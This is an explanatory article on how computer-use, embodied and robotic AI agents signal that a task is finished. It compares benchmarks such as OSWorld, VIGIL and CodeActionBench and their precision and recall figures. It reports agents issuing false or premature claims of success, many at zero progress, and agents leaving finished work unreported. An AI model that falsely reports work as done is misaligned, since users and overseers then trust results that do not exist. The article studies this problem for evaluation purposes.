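# How Reliably AI Agents Signal That a Task Is Finished: False, Premature and Missed DONE Actions in Computer Use and Games

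## How an agent declares a task finished, and the ways it can be wrong

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a computer on a person's behalf. It uses a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model receives a screenshot, chooses a mouse or keyboard action, and repeats this with a new screenshot until the work is over. Related agents use phones, play games or move through simulated houses. In most of these settings, nothing in the environment indicates success, so the agent must decide when the task is finished. It then ends the run with a special action, often named DONE. Other systems call it finish, complete, stop or report.

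Anyone who hands a task to an agent relies on this signal. If the agent issues DONE when an expense claim is only half filled in, the user wrongly believes the claim has been submitted. If the agent submits the claim and then keeps clicking, it wastes time and money and may spoil a correct result.

### The agent loop

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a study of small agents that run on local hardware, describes the usual cycle. At each step, the model receives the task instruction, the current screenshot and a limited record of earlier screenshots and its responses to them. It returns an action in a fixed format, such as a click at given coordinates or text to type. Software carries out the action and takes the next screenshot.

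An agent might be asked to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation that is already open. It could select the slides in the side panel, click the duplicate command in a menu, and receive a screenshot showing two new slides. The agent can then issue DONE or do something more, such as saving the file, which the instruction doesn't mention.

A run ends when the agent issues DONE, declares that the task cannot be done, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, set the budget at 15 steps in its first experiments. Budgets have grown since, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with much longer tasks, allows up to 500 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps on average on that benchmark when it worked one action at a time.

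A larger budget does not by itself make an agent better at judging when to stop. When Lee and Choi gave two small models more steps or a longer history, fewer runs used up their budget, but the models more often falsely claimed to have finished instead of succeeding.

### Why stopping is a judgment

For a run to succeed, the computer must be in a particular state, called the goal condition. A benchmark tests this condition with a check that the agent never sees.

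OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, illustrates how such a check works. Its tasks use common programs such as Chrome, Thunderbird, GIMP and the LibreOffice suite. (Many studies report 361 tasks because they leave out eight that need Google Drive.) Each task starts from a prepared virtual machine and has its own evaluation script. One part of the script, the getter, extracts something from the machine's final state, such as a modified spreadsheet, the text in a window or the browser's cookies. A second part, the evaluator, compares it with what the task requires. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script reads the cookie data directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, points out that an agent is not penalised for reaching the target state through an unexpected series of actions.

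The agent sees only screenshots, sometimes together with an accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the elements on the screen. Xie and colleagues therefore model a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the machine is in a state *s*<sub>t</sub>, but the agent receives only an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>. It chooses an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, which leads to a new state *s*<sub>t+1</sub> and a new partial observation *o*<sub>t+1</sub>. A reward function assigns a score between 0 and 1 based on the states and actions. Whether the goal has been met depends on *s*, but the agent can use only the instruction and its observations so far to decide whether to issue DONE. Two different states can produce nearly the same screenshot. For example, an edited spreadsheet can look finished on screen while the file on disk still holds the old values.

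OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* warns that if the pause after an action is too short, the next screenshot may show the screen from before the action. An agent that has just clicked Save may then see no change and have to guess whether to wait, click again or stop.

The check can also pass work that looks unfinished on screen. According to the same documentation, some tasks run extra commands before evaluation, such as saving open files. An agent that doesn't save its work can therefore pass these tasks but fail others, and it has no way to tell which kind it is working on.

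These gaps are often harmless in short tasks. When OSWorld appeared, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks and people completed about 72%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the same model completed only 20.6% of 108 tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. A typical task there takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, and the final state must satisfy about 27 checkpoints. New messages can also change the requirements midway. The last screenshot shows only a small part of the required final state, and the agents often skipped the checks that would have covered the rest. They also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

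### Where the DONE action comes from

The best-known proposal for an explicit signal comes from research on embodied navigation, where an agent moves through a simulated building towards a place or an object. In some early work, an episode ended in success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) advised against this in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, because an agent could stumble on the goal without recognising that it had reached it. They recommended adding a dedicated action, which they proposed calling DONE, and evaluating the agent's position when it issues that action, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode". If the agent never issues DONE, the episode fails, even if the agent passed right by the goal.

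They also fixed what counts as close. For a point or an object, the default threshold is twice the width of the agent's body, measured along the shortest walkable path so that a spot behind a wall does not qualify. Success then enters their main measure, SPL (success weighted by path length):

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*<sub>i</sub> · *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> / max(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> the length of the shortest path in episode *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> the length of the path the agent took. *S*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the agent issued DONE within the threshold and 0 otherwise. An agent that never issues DONE scores 0 for the episode, and one that issues it within the threshold after travelling twice the shortest distance scores 0.5.

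Not all later benchmarks adopted the rule. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with ten earlier embodied ones. Four of the ten give the agent a stop action, and in the other six the evaluator ends the task. The paper's own benchmark scores the agent's final report separately from the state of the simulated home. Many games also end automatically when the player wins.

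For desktop tasks, Xie and colleagues added three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, to the mouse and keyboard commands. An agent uses FAIL when it judges a task infeasible. Their benchmark, OSWorld, contains 30 infeasible tasks, such as requests for a feature that the program no longer has or never had. Other systems use a single terminate action with a status attached. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), a study of impossible instructions, counts a termination as correct only if the status matches the expected one. Some agents in that study wrote their refusal as an ordinary answer instead, so the evaluation searches such answers for phrases like "cannot proceed" and converts those it finds into a terminate action with the status "failure".

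In web benchmarks, the agent gives its answer in the same action that signals it is finished. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. The WebArena prompt reproduced in *NNetNav* (2024) includes a stop action, described as "Issue this action when you are done". An agent asked for a sum of money may end its run with *stop [$279.49]*. For such questions, the hidden check compares the answer with a reference by exact match, by looking for required words, or by having a language model judge whether the two mean the same. For tasks that change something on a site, the check examines databases and page contents.

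*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) keeps both uses but gives them separate names. The agent can call *done()* or send a closing message to the user, and a run stops after 50 browser actions even if the agent has done neither.

### The four outcomes

Apart from declarations of failure, a run can end in four ways, depending on whether the agent reached the goal condition and whether it issued DONE.

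| | Agent issues DONE | Agent does not issue DONE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Correct DONE | Missed DONE |
| Goal not reached | False DONE | Unfinished run |

A DONE is false if the agent issues it when the goal condition does not hold. An agent can try everything the task asked for and still get the wrong result. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that asks for the first textbox on each of three slides to be aligned to the right, the centre or the left. The hidden check passes only if the alignment of the text inside the box changes. An agent that moves the boxes themselves, looks at the slides and issues DONE has issued a false DONE, even though it left no step out.

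A premature DONE is a false DONE issued before the agent has attempted all the required steps. Lee and Choi show an agent that declared a document task complete before modifying the document. When they sampled the same model again from the same screen, one of the alternatives was a click on the text that needed editing. After a premature DONE, it may therefore be enough to make the agent continue, and the model may already be able to produce a useful next action. In the textbox case, continuing doesn't help until the agent detects that it has misread the instruction.

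A missed DONE is a run in which the goal was met but the agent did not signal completion. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind users, an agent created a new Excel sheet as requested but did not signal that it had finished. It kept activating the same control, which created more sheets.

An agent can also end a task by declaring FAIL. This is an error on a feasible task, even though the agent hasn't falsely claimed success. On an infeasible task, FAIL is correct and any DONE is false, because no state of the machine can satisfy the request.

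Studies do not use these terms uniformly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as

¬ goalMet(*output*<sub>last</sub>, endReq(*H*)),

i.e. the last output does not meet the end requirements of the task. This takes in runs where the agent attempted every step and got one wrong, which makes it closer to false DONE in general. The same work defines a "termination miss" as further activity after the agent has produced its final answer. An agent that puts the machine in the right state and never reports it falls outside that definition, because there is no final answer to count from. *Are We There Yet?* goes the other way and places stopping too early and failing to stop in one category. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only after a look at what each of them counted.

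### Counting the errors: an example of 100 runs

Suppose that an agent attempts 100 feasible tasks, with the following constructed results:

- 50 runs end in a correct DONE;
- 10 runs reach the goal, but the agent does not signal it and the budget runs out with the goal condition still in place;
- 30 runs end in a false DONE;
- 10 runs exhaust the budget with the goal unmet.

The agent issued DONE 80 times and was right 50 times, so its precision, the share of DONEs that are correct, is 62.5% (50/80). A user who receives a DONE needs this figure to judge how far to believe it. The agent's recall, the share of achieved goals that it signalled, is 83.3% (50/60). A very cautious agent could have high precision but low recall, while one that issues DONE on every run would have perfect recall but poor precision.

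The agent's success rate over the same 100 runs depends on the scoring rule. It is 60% if only the final state counts, since this includes the ten runs that reached the goal without a DONE, and 50% if a success requires a correct DONE, as Anderson and colleagues recommended.

| | Only the final state counts | Correct DONE required |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 60 | 50 |
| Failed runs | 40 | 50 |
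| False DONEs as a share of failed runs | 30/40 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False DONEs as a share of all runs | 30/100 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |

OSWorld follows the first rule for its ordinary tasks. Its documented evaluation procedure gives an ordinary task a score of zero if the last action is FAIL, but it doesn't require the last action to be DONE. A run that exhausts its budget with the right file in place scores the same as one that the agent ended with DONE. An infeasible task scores 1 if the last action was FAIL and 0 otherwise.

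The share of failed runs that end in a false DONE is a common way to describe how agents fail, but it is easy to misread. In the example, changing the scoring rule lowers it from 75% to 60%, even though the agent's behavior is the same. It can also rise when an agent improves. If the ten exhausted runs became correct DONEs, the share under the first rule would rise from 75% to 100% (30 of 30), while precision would improve from 50/80 to 60/90 and false DONEs would still make up 30% of all runs. The share of all runs that end in a false DONE is a safer measure of how often a user will receive a wrong DONE.

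The calculation also assumes that the goal condition still held in the ten unsignalled runs when the budget ran out. If the agent had undone its own result in four of them, say by adding unwanted sheets to a workbook, the score under the first rule would be 56%, and false DONEs would make up 30 of 44 failures, or about 68%. A check made only at the end would record those four as ordinary failures, so an evaluator has to test the goal condition during the run as well to find them.

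Precision depends on the difficulty of the tasks and not only on the agent's habits in stopping. The agent in the example issues DONE in five-sixths of the runs where it reaches the goal and in three-quarters of those where it does not. If *p* is the share of runs that reach the goal, then

precision = (5/6)*p* / [(5/6)*p* + (3/4)(1 − *p*)].

Precision is about 82% when *p* is 0.8, close to the best score on OSWorld-Verified in June 2026, and about 22% when *p* is 0.2, close to the best score on OSWorld 2.0. Real agents may well stop differently on long tasks, so these are not estimates of their precision. But they show that precision measured on short tasks cannot be assumed to hold on long ones.

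Published recall figures can also cover a narrower set of runs. Lee and Choi tested a completion gate, a rule that a proposed DONE must pass before it takes effect. Their gate accepts DONE only if further samples from the same model all agree. On 269 tasks in which the agent proposed DONE at least once, the gate accepted it in 132 runs that succeeded and 101 that failed, a precision of 56.7%. Recall was 100%, because no task with a rejected DONE counted as a success. This recall figure does not measure how often the agent reached the goal without ever proposing DONE, since such runs would not trigger the gate and are therefore excluded from the calculation.

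Mistakes in the hidden check also carry over into all of these measures. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. One task is to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. Another is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check requires the time to be noon, which the instruction never mentions. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, lists similar cases among its reasons for revising the benchmark in July 2025. It had marked a task to change the background of VS Code, a code editor, as infeasible, but models later managed it with an extension. The original check would have given zero to an agent that did this and issued DONE, and full marks to one that gave up with FAIL.

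## Reaching the goal and reporting it: experiments that score the two separately

A single success score can count a missed DONE and an unfinished run as the same failure. Navigation research has long partly addressed this with the oracle success rate, which counts an episode as a success if the agent came within the threshold distance of the goal at any step. The ordinary success rate depends on where the agent stopped. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats a large difference between the two rates as a sign that an agent has trouble learning when to stop. The comparison is limited because a stop action alone doesn't show whether the agent believes it has arrived. An agent that stops in the wrong room may instead have given up.

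*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VIGIL, a benchmark that makes the agent state what it has achieved and scores that statement separately from whether it reached the goal.

### How VIGIL works

VIGIL runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors, and includes houses generated by ProcTHOR. It has 1,000 fixed episodes, 125 in each of eight task families. Four families each test a single ability with a small step budget, and the other four combine several abilities.

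| Task family | What the agent must do before it reports | Step budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Click on a named object that is in view | 5 |
| State verification | See whether an object is on or off, open or closed | 5 |
| Distance approach | Move to within 1.5 m of a visible object | 12 |
| View search | Find an object that is out of view at the start | 20 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and operate it or pick it up | 25 |
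| Sequential manipulation | Complete a chain, such as opening a container and moving what is inside | 30 |
| Search and interact | Find an object, then operate it or pick it up | 35 |
| Constraint resolving | Deal with an obstacle, then operate an object | 40 |

At each step, the agent receives one first-person colour image, with no map, position or message about whether its last action worked. Its only memory is a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, click on a point in the image with a stated intention such as "open", or report.

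In VIGIL, the agent reports with a DONE action, which consists of a status and a short justification. The status can be success, fail, on, off, open, closed, unsafe or invalid. Only the agent can issue DONE. If it uses up its step budget or sends too many malformed actions, the episode ends without a report.

Chen and colleagues withheld feedback because an agent told "the door is now open" could report correctly by repeating the message. Such a report would give no evidence that the agent can judge the state of the room from what it sees. In the prompt, they also warn the agent twice not to claim completion just because the scene looks plausible.

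### The two scores

Let *s*<sub>T</sub> be the hidden state of the home at the end of an episode, *G* the goal condition and *a*<sub>T</sub> the agent's last action. World completion *W* and benchmark success *B* are then

*W* = 1 if *s*<sub>T</sub> satisfies *G*, and 0 otherwise;

*B* = 1 if *s*<sub>T</sub> satisfies *G*, *a*<sub>T</sub> is a report, and the report matches *s*<sub>T</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

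Averaging *W* and *B* over all episodes gives two percentages. Their difference, Δ = *W* − *B*, is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

In the seven families that set a goal, the status "success" matches if *W* = 1, and "fail", "unsafe" or "invalid" match if *W* = 0. In state verification, the agent has nothing to change, so *W* is 1 if the object's state is observable when the episode ends, and the report must give the right label. Most models exceed 80% in *W* on this family because the object is in view from the start.

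An agent that fails and says so has reported accurately, but its *B* is still 0 because the goal condition does not hold, so *B* does not measure the accuracy of reports. For coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends two fully separate scores, one for the task and one for whether the report's claims agree with the records of the run.

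*W* also depends only on the final state, so an agent that comes within 1.5 m of a sofa and then moves away scores the same as one that never arrived. (View search is an exception, because its condition stays satisfied once the object has come into view.) *SCOPER* (2026), another test of embodied agents, uses a step-by-step record of the goal to count failed episodes in which the goal held at some point but the agent did not stop or later undid it. VIGIL's gap leaves out goals that an agent reached and then lost, so it probably understates missed DONEs in navigation tasks.

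### Equal achievement, unequal success

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and analysed ten of them in detail. Doubao-Seed-1.8, a closed model from ByteDance, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, reached the goal almost equally often, with a *W* of 40.4% and 39.9%. Their benchmark success rates differed by 19.7 percentage points, at 37.1% and 17.4%.

InternVL lost most of its points on easy tasks. In pixel grounding, it clicked on the right object in 79.2% of episodes but achieved benchmark success in only 16.0%. The difference is 79 episodes in which it only had left to report. Across all families, it reached the goal in 399 episodes and never reported in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movement commands.

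Other models had the opposite problem and often issued false reports, meaning reports whose status did not match the hidden state. GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0% of all episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. InternVL instead used up its budget without reporting in 66.1% of episodes. Qwen3-VL-32B had both problems, running out of steps without a report in 44.6% of episodes and issuing false reports in about a quarter.

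The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before answering reached the goal less often than the ordinary version (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher benchmark success rate (26.4% against 18.9%). Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why.

When the models reported correctly, each took an average of between 0.9 and 1.9 steps to do so after first reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missing or wrong reports, not slow ones. However, these averages cover only the episodes that ended in a correct report, and two of the families allow just five steps. An agent that needed a few more steps to report would run out of steps there and count as never having reported. This may explain some of InternVL's 79 lost clicking episodes, although its tendency to keep moving suggests that extra steps would not rescue all of them.

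The gap shrinks on longer tasks, but this isn't evidence of better reporting, because Δ cannot be larger than *W* and most models rarely complete those tasks. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 1.6% of the constraint-resolving episodes, so it had almost no successes to misreport. The losses are clearest in the short families and in approach-and-interact, where Qwen3.6-27B reached the goal in 54.4% of episodes and correctly reported it in 28.8%.

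State verification can reveal an error that a bare stop action cannot. In one episode, the agent has to report whether a microwave is open or closed. The microwave is closed and in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", while Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported "open" from the same image. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave, moved forward and then reported "closed" about a blue microwave on a counter. The label was correct, but the report was scored as false because the target's state was not observable at that point.

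Part of the loss in this family comes from the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robotics, had a *W* of 94.4% on state verification but a *B* of zero, because it reported only "success" or "fail", which the matching rule does not accept for these questions.

### Why the gap alone misleads

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a gap of 1.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 has one of 4.1. A small gap doesn't show that an agent reports reliably, because Δ covers only episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and false claims of success occur in the others. In the seven families with a goal to achieve, an agent that claimed success at the end of every episode would have a gap of zero.

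Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this. It ended the episode with a report in 94% of the cases where it had reached the goal and in 91.7% of those where it had not, so a report was almost no evidence of success. Gemini also reported far too often after failing (57.4%), but much less often than after succeeding (99.3%).

The last two columns below use the paper's counts to allow a more direct comparison, and correspond to precision and recall. They cover the 875 episodes of the seven families with a goal, and assume that all false claims of success came from these families. The false-report rates of the last two models are averages over two runs.

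| Model | *W* | *B* | Gap | False reports | Success claims that were right | Reached goals correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 24.6% | 67% | 98% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 37.2% | 43% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 54.0% | 34% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 69.9% | 19% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 | 25.8% | 45% | 43% |
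| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 10.0% | 68% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 4's success claims were right about one time in five, and Gemini's two times in three. InternVL, which has the largest gap in the table, made very few success claims, but they were right about as often as Gemini's. A user who acts on each success claim would be better served by InternVL than by Claude Sonnet 4, although InternVL's benchmark success is lower.

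Chen and colleagues also recalculated *B* as if every episode had ended with the report "success", changing nothing else. This raises *B* from 17.4% to 29.1% for InternVL and from 18.9% to 28.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. It lowers *B* for the other eight models, for example from 21.1% to 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues take Claude's drop as confirmation that its problem is mismatched reports.

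The drop has a simpler cause. "Success" is never the right label in state verification, so no episode in that family counts as a benchmark success in the recalculation. In the other seven families, always claiming success would have given Claude 160 benchmark successes instead of 154. *B* does not penalise claiming success after a failure, so training a model to maximise *B* would not discourage such claims. The false-report rate therefore has to be reported alongside *B*.

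### Claims of success without any progress

VIGIL scores progress on each task from 0 to 1, combining conditions such as the distance to the target and the state of the object. For each of the ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came at zero progress. Claude Sonnet 4 made 650 false claims, 88% of them at zero. False claims were rare or absent at progress above 0.75, when the task was nearly finished.

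Many of these are likely to be premature DONEs, but zero progress doesn't prove it. An agent that clicks on a refrigerator door from too far away changes nothing and receives no error message. If it then reports success, its progress may still be zero even though it attempted the step. In one refrigerator episode in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the door and then reported success, while other models sent wrong reports, some after failed attempts to open it.

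Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the claims at zero progress. The agent may misjudge the state of the home, for example by mistaking an attempted action for a completed one. Or it may send the report as a default way to end the episode, regardless of the evidence. Their study cannot distinguish between the two because it observes only what the agent does. An agent that wrongly sees an open door sends the same report status as one that has nothing left to try, and the scoring compares that status with the simulator's state.

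The rarity of "fail" reports seems to favour misjudgment, since an agent that only wanted to end the episode could have done so by reporting "fail". Subtracting correct reports of success and false reports from all reports leaves accurate admissions of failure in only 0.6% of Gemini's episodes and 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's, though in 10.8% of GPT-5.4's. This is weak evidence, because a model may have learned in training to end tasks by claiming success by default.

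*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) compares navigation agents' closing self-assessments with where they actually stopped. In one failed episode, the agent stopped 3.99 m from the goal and claimed to have arrived. In another, it searched the hallways near its starting point, ran down a corridor and guessed, stopping 18.49 m from the goal, and it reported that it had not reached the goal. Both episodes ended with the same action, and only the self-assessment distinguishes them.

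Better images or a closer look before reporting could help an agent that misjudges the scene, but more evidence may change little for one that reports by default, which would need a reason to continue or to admit failure. To tell the two apart, experimenters could ask the agent about the state of the target when it reports, in a setup where its answer does not end the episode.

### What happens when the agent learns that it is stuck

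An agent might fail to report because it used up its budget bumping into furniture. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action. One indicates that an obstacle blocked the agent's movement, and the other that the object it tried to operate was beyond the 1.5 m limit. A physical robot would get similar information from its joints and motor controllers. Neither signal indicates whether the agent has reached the goal or should report.

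All ten models ran the same episodes with and without the signals. The table gives the changes for six of them in percentage points.

| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
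| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini, Doubao, Qwen3.6-27B and the related Qwen3.5-27B gained in both scores. Without the signals, an agent that walks into a table sees a nearly unchanged image and may repeat the move instead of going around. Gemini's blocked moves fell from 2.76 to 1.12 per episode, and its repeated identical clicks fell from 0.78 to 0.16. It then reached the goal in more episodes, and because it already reported nearly every goal it reached, *B* rose almost as much as *W*. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in *B* than in *W*, so some of its improvement must have come from reporting goals it would previously have reached but not reported.

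InternVL also ran into fewer obstacles, 7.38 per episode instead of 11.94, but it did not reach more goals, and the number of missing reports did not fall. Blocked movement was therefore not the main reason for the missing reports.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed differently. Its episodes lengthened from 6.8 to 10.8 steps on average and its false reports fell by 23 points, apparently because the signals kept it from claiming success so early. But it rarely reached the goal in the extra steps, and more of its episodes used up the budget without a report. Chen and colleagues describe this as converting false reports into missing ones.

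That description covers only part of the change. Missing reports rose by 8.5 points and benchmark success by 0.9, which leaves 13.6 of the 23 points. By the study's definitions, the episodes behind that remainder must have ended either with an accurate admission of failure or at the limit on malformed actions. If many were admissions, the signals improved Claude's reports in a way that users would value but *B* does not measure.

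The experiment also provides mixed evidence on whether feedback makes a DONE more reliable. Gemini made fewer false reports, but mainly because it failed less often. Its ratio of false reports to failed episodes only fell from roughly 58% to 54%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio fell from about 93% to 65%, the largest change among the closed models, even though its benchmark success improved the least.

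Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a model's reports already depended on the state of the home before the signals were added. The grouping is not very sharp. Doubao, which they place in the state-dependent group, reported in 61.1% of the episodes where it had failed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B, which they place outside that group, reported in 55.0% of its failed episodes. Its gap of 4.3 points is also close to Doubao's 3.3. The Qwen model gained only 4.0 points in *W* and 1.4 in *B*.

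*SCOPER* includes a test with a stronger signal, in which the model receives a message after each movement or manipulation on whether the action had its intended effect. This message would also cover an action that was within reach but failed for another reason, such as a click on the wrong part of a door.

### How stable the VIGIL results are

The prompt's two warnings against claiming success too easily could explain the models' habits, so Chen and colleagues removed both and reran 20 open-weight configurations. Overall *W* changed by at most 3.5 points and *B* by at most 4.8. InternVL failed to report in 68.2% of episodes without the warnings, compared with 66.1% with them.

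Scores for individual families changed more than the totals. Without the warnings, benchmark success on state verification rose from 51.2% to 71.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and fell from 47.2% to 20.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The test left out all closed models, so it is unknown whether the warnings affected the false reports of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4. Repeated runs with the original prompt, again only for open-weight models, gave very similar results, with *B* within 1 point of the two-run average in 19 of the 20 configurations.

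Chen and colleagues name two limitations. They tested one simulator with one way of controlling the agent, so the results may not carry over to realistic images, physical robots or other interfaces. The compulsory report may also produce errors that would stay hidden if the agent only had to stop. For example, an agent that stops in front of a closed microwave makes no visible error until it has to choose between "open" and "closed".

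### Newer models in CodeActionBench

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and all the models in VIGIL have newer successors. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these successors in September 2026 on a different kind of task, in which the agent controls a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools or writing short Python programs. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. The paper tested nine configurations, each consisting of a model and its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its context). Each configuration attempted every task three times, for 75 attempts per configuration.

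The agent ends an attempt by calling a tool named *done*, with a written report and a claim that it succeeded (a DONE) or failed. A hidden check then examines the physical result. For 21 tasks it looks at the final state, and for the other four it also accepts a required event during the attempt, such as pressing a bell.

Lyu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra ended 90.7% of its attempts with a correct claim about whether it had succeeded, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 66.7% or 56.0%, depending on the harness. These are percentages of all 75 attempts and include correct admissions of failure. The precision of success claims is calculated only from attempts in which the agent claimed success.

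| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 55 of 75 (73.3%) | 37 of 75 (49.3%) | 34 of 75 (45.3%) |
| Attempts ended with *done* | 72 of 75 (96.0%) | 63 of 75 (84.0%) | 54 of 75 (72.0%) |
| Success claims that were right | 54 of 57 (94.7%) | 36 of 49 (73.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Failed attempts with a false success claim | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
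| Failed attempts with an admission of failure | 14 of 20 (70.0%) | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 12 of 41 (29.3%) |
| Failed attempts with no claim | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 18 of 41 (43.9%) |

GPT-6 Astra's claims of success were correct in 54 of 57 cases, compared with about three in four for Claude Opus 5. Part of this difference is because Astra succeeded more often. But if Astra had succeeded only as often as Opus did with the reference harness, and its reporting habits had stayed the same, about 86% of its claims would still have been correct. Astra also reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, which the models in VIGIL hardly ever did.

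The harness affected how often Opus reported finishing. Opus ended 63 attempts with *done* in the reference harness and 54 in Claude Code. In these three configurations, every attempt without a claim hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time, so what the agent would have claimed is unknown.

The other six configurations mostly ran out of budget. Across all nine configurations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts (70.3%) ended without any claim, and 74 ended with a false claim of success. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 claims, 19 of them false claims of success. Claude Sonnet 5 called *done* in only six attempts. In only two attempts did an agent succeed but report failure.

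The step from Claude Sonnet 4's 19% to Astra's 95% is weak evidence of a year's progress in judging when a task is finished, because the two studies have no model in common and CodeActionBench makes the judgment easier. Its agents receive the measured position of the robot's arms, the opening of the grippers, and signals when a finger touches something or a movement fails. They are also prompted to trust the measured result over the command they gave. VIGIL withholds all of this by design. CodeActionBench also uses a single fixed scene for each task, so its 75 attempts are three tries at each of 25 situations, and a few difficult tasks can account for many of the errors. Astra's figure for failed attempts is based on only 20 cases.

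The same model failed to signal some of its successes in a navigation test. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra follow written directions through buildings in 50 episodes. The agent stopped in 21 of them, 18 times within 3 m of the goal and three times outside that range, so 86% of its stops were right. The other 29 episodes continued until the budget ran out, and in eight of these the agent was at the goal when they ended. It therefore left 8 of its 26 successes unsignalled, compared with none of 55 in CodeActionBench. The navigation software ran its own checks before accepting a stop, so the model's judgment is not the only possible cause. In one of the eight, however, the agent was 0.68 m from the goal when the budget ran out, and its last decision was to move forward rather than stop.

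## False and premature DONE on desktops, phones and the web

An agent on a desktop usually gets less feedback than GPT-6 Astra did in CodeActionBench, where signals from the robot showed whether a movement had worked. A screenshot shows part of one machine at one moment, and the rest of what the task requires may be in a file, on a server or further down the page.

### How a false DONE arises

Before issuing DONE, an agent turns the instruction into a list of steps, acts, and reads the next screenshot to see what its action changed. It commits the result with a click such as Save or Send, then decides whether the outcome matches the instruction. An error at any of these points leads to a false DONE if the agent doesn't catch it later.

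An agent may lose part of the instruction at the outset or along the way. For *Are We There Yet?*, eight blind people gave a desktop agent 1,258 commands over three weeks, and the researchers reran the commands with four more models. One command asked for Arial at size 14, and agents sometimes changed the typeface but not the size. Another asked for a footer with a centred page number, and the agent inserted the number without centring it. Both errors leave a visible change that matches half of the request. Across the five models, 2,148 attempts completed at least one required step without finishing the task, and 481 of them (22.4%) lost part of the instruction. In these attempts, GPT-5 completed an average of 68.3% of the required steps before it went wrong.

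The screen can also change between the screenshot and the action. In a booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up moves continuously across the page. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the pop-up has moved. The published trace covers only the missed click, which would lead to a false DONE if the agent assumed the click had worked and based the rest of its work on that.

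Requirements can go out of date in the same way. In a purchase-order task from the same benchmark, chat messages arrive while the agent is working. One overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and vendor constraints. An agent that finishes the order as first described has met the user's original requirements but not the current ones.

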